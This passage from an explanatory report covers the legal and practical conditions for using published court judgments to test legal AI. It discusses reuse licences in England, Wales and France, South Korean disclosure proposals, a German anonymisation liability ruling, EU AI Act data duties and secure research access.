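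The texts may also change after release, since people can complain that the corporation failed to hide a detail, or ask it to hide more because of their circumstances. Testers should record the date of their copy, because a later team that repeats the test may get a different score on altered texts.

### Reuse licences in Europe

Many European courts publish judgments online and control their reuse through a licence. *Licensing of Reuse of Judgments* (Baste, Esayas and Langford, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe, compares England and Wales, France, Estonia, Finland and Norway on whether a licence exists, whether users need approval, the terms, and any technical limits.

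In England and Wales, the state owns copyright in judgments, which gives the National Archives a legal basis for requiring people to apply for a separate licence for computational analysis. "Computational analysis" has no clear definition, and Baste and colleagues think that even summarising a judgment with a language model might count.

Applicants have to fill in a long form explaining how they will monitor bias, prevent re-identification, and tell people that the records may not be representative. The last requirement is useful for legal AI because it makes developers address selection bias before they start work. Reviewers then assess the project against nine principles, including the dignity and independence of the courts. Licences typically last five years for established uses and are often shorter for research and experiments.

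In practice, approval seems to be a modest obstacle. In 2024 the National Archives received about five applications a month and rejected few, though it often asked applicants to change their plans. It didn't actively monitor whether users kept to the terms. These figures don't count researchers who gave up before applying.

Two of the conditions could cause problems for testers. A licence ends for any judgment that a court withdraws, so a research group may have to delete part of its test set. Applicants must also say how they will stop others from scraping the judgments, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a benchmark that anyone can download. However, most English judgments keep the parties' names, so an approved auditor could use surnames to estimate ethnicity. She would need a separate legal basis for processing personal data.

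France's Open Licence 2.0 lets anyone reuse published court decisions without approval, commercially or not, if they name the source and the date of the last update. The top civil and criminal court recommends that users refresh their copies at least every 72 hours. The courts replace the parties' names before publication, and may hide the names of judges and others at risk. The terms repeat the criminal ban on profiling judges. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €1.5 million and excluded from public contracts.

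| Task | England and Wales | France | Japan, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a model on many judgments | With approval, free | Allowed, free | Allowed, after buying the database |
| Guess ethnicity from parties' names | Possible for most judgments | Not possible | Not possible |
| Compare named judges | Depends on the approved project | A crime | No ban in the Act, but contracts may limit it |
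| Share a test set | Restricted by the anti-scraping condition | Allowed with attribution | Depends on the contract |

Baste and colleagues cite a French government comparison indicating that Estonia requires users to sign an agreement. They describe Norway's system as more closed and question whether it complies with the EU's Open Data Directive. Their sample also includes Finland, and some countries in the sample hardly regulate reuse at all.

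Once a court has opened its judgments for reuse, the directive requires any conditions it attaches to be objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest. A public body that refuses a request must give reasons and explain how to appeal, and it generally can't grant one company exclusive rights. If a European court gave commercial publishers bulk access but refused a university project, as SOQUIJ did in Quebec, it would find the refusal hard to defend. The directive doesn't require courts to publish their judgments, and Baste and colleagues find no general duty to do so in the European Convention on Human Rights either.

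### Proposals in South Korea

South Korea's judiciary has discussed opening its records but has not yet committed to a new system. In July 2025, the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Committee, which advises the head of the courts' administration, recommended wider access to judgments for AI training, according to MLex's *South Korean judicial panel urges broader access to court data* (2025).

Asia Business Daily's *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees* reports that, at a conference in May 2026, Judge Lee Jeonghyun suggested that the courts abolish the viewing fee, offer a flat monthly subscription, or charge only after the first 100 judgments a month. The third option would help lawyers and members of the public more than testers, because someone who needed 1,000 judgments in one month would still pay for 900. A subscription would help testers more if it allowed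 bulk downloads.

Lee argues for restoring company names because the country's privacy law doesn't treat company information as personal. With the names visible, an auditor could check whether a system favours large companies. Judge Kim Jaenam, who objects on privacy grounds, added that people with access to large numbers of judgments might use AI to find the court most likely to rule in their favour.

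In June 2026 the courts' administration announced plans for an AI system that would let the public search for judgments in everyday language, according to Edaily's *법원, AI 활용 '지능형 판결문검색 시스템' 구축 추진* (2026). The system would help people find relevant judgments, but it wouldn't give testers the complete set needed to find out what the search missed.

Lawyers appear to support more openness. Asia Business Daily's *94% of Lawyers Support Greater Disclosure of Court Rulings* reports that 94.2% of 2,096 Seoul Bar Association members surveyed in September favoured wider disclosure of judgments. The margin of error from chance is only about one percentage point. A greater concern is that lawyers who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply to an online survey.

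The survey also provides little evidence of support for open data. Of the respondents, 55.9% wanted different rules for lawyers and non-lawyers, most often to stop non-lawyers from collecting judgments for profit. On how the rules should differ, 37.6% chose giving access only to lawyers. If only those who wanted different rules were asked this question, about 21% of all respondents would exclude the public. Lawyer-only access would exclude most computer scientists who test legal AI. Only 10.6% mentioned the value of judgments for AI and big data.

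Litigants might give different answers, since their privacy is at stake. On the question that affected their own privacy, 61.9% of the lawyers surveyed supported being named in judgments, and most of those preferred a system that let lawyers opt out.

### Who answers for a name the court missed

Anyone who copies published judgments risks copying a court's mistakes. In May 2022 a Berlin court released a decision without fully removing the name of a lawyer who was in financial trouble, and openJur, a free, donation-funded database, copied it. The lawyer noticed almost a year later and complained, and openJur removed the name within 20 minutes. He sued anyway, as heise online's *Anonymization error* reports.

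On 9 May 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that openJur was not liable to the lawyer, whose claims relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on German civil law. The GDPR allows exceptions for journalism. The lawyer argued that copying texts isn't journalism, but the court pointed out that openJur requests decisions from courts, chooses which to publish and writes its own summaries. It added that the exception for scientific purposes should apply too.

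On the civil claim, the court accepted that the publication had violated the lawyer's rights but found that openJur's conduct was justified. German law treats courts as a privileged source that others may trust. openJur had no duty to check the text until someone gave it a concrete reason for doubt, and it acted at once when that happened.

Under the ruling, a university that publishes a test set of German judgments would have a reasonable defence if it copied the texts unchanged from an official site, had a scientific purpose, and removed names promptly on request. But this was a first-instance decision, and the lawyer could appeal.

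A company that trains a language model is in a weaker position. It may copy everything it can find, without the selection that persuaded the Hamburg court, and it can't delete a name from a trained model in 20 minutes. It could remove the judgment from its dataset and block the name in the model's answers, but the ruling doesn't show whether that would be enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

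The EU AI Act is the main binding law on AI in German criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Germany* (2026). It classes some uses of AI as high-risk and places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. In the justice system, the high-risk category covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. An AI research assistant sold only to law firms would normally fall outside this category, but the same product would probably be high-risk if sold to judges for that work. Adrian and Heinrich point out that pseudonymisation software is not high-risk.

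Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also look for possible biases and gaps in the data. A company that trained a drafting aid for German judges on the few per cent of judgments that courts publish would have to consider whether those judgments resemble the unpublished ones. The Act sets no minimum coverage, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether the data are representative enough.

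A provider may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The simulated audits in which synthetic records hid large gaps between groups would help it show this. The provider must limit access to the data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Data on sex or on whether someone had a lawyer isn't in the Act's sensitive category, so ordinary data protection rules apply.

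This permission has limited value if nobody has recorded the sensitive data. For example, a company that buys pseudonymised judgments can't process ethnicities that the texts don't mention. It also applies only to the provider, so an outside auditor can't rely on it.

Article 74 gives regulators much stronger rights than outside testers have. Regulators can demand full access to a high-risk system's training and test datasets, including remotely where appropriate, and can obtain its source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They could look for contamination by comparing the test cases with the training data, which no customer of Lexis or Westlaw can do. But they must protect trade secrets and can't interfere with judges' decisions. Their access also doesn't cover decisions that the courts never gave the company.

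The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This would at least give judges a figure to question, which South Korean judges did not have when their AI system launched.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as justice, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Readers can check which dates apply in the current version of Article 113. The 2024 text also gives providers of older systems for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A court could therefore use a system for years before its provider had to meet the data requirements.

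### Secure research access

Courts can also let researchers analyse full records without giving them copies. An approved researcher logs in to a protected computer system and runs her analysis there. Staff release the results only after checking that they don't reveal anyone's identity.

Through its Data First programme, the Ministry of Justice for England and Wales has linked records from the criminal, civil and family courts and removed direct identifiers. Accredited researchers can study the records in the Office for National Statistics' Secure Research Service. The records consist mainly of details from case-management systems, such as the offence and the sentence, rather than the texts of judgments. They would suit an audit of software that predicts sentences from such details, but they couldn't be used to test an AI legal research assistant.

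To audit a predictor, a researcher could bring in a copy, run it on 20,000 past cases, and compare its errors by sex and ethnicity where staff recorded them. She would take out only a table of error rates, so nobody outside would see an individual record. A second team with access could run the same code on the same records, which is difficult with China Judgments Online because cases disappear from the site.

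Secure systems usually have no open internet connection, so the researcher can't send records to a commercial AI product on the company's servers. The company would have to install a copy inside the secure system or give the court a way to run it. Output checks can also prevent the researcher from reporting results for small groups. If the rules require at least 10 people in every cell of a table, she can't report an error rate for eight foreign women without lawyers, even if the software got all eight cases wrong. She could combine several years of cases to reach the minimum, though the software's accuracy may have changed in that time.

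Japan's new corporation would be a natural host for such a service, since it will hold both the original and the pseudonymised judgments. But the Act lets the corporation use the originals only to prepare and manage the database, and permits wider research only on the pseudonymised texts. Parliament would probably have to change the law before researchers could test name-removal software on the originals there. The government must review the Act five years after its main provisions take effect, so the review would fall in 2032.
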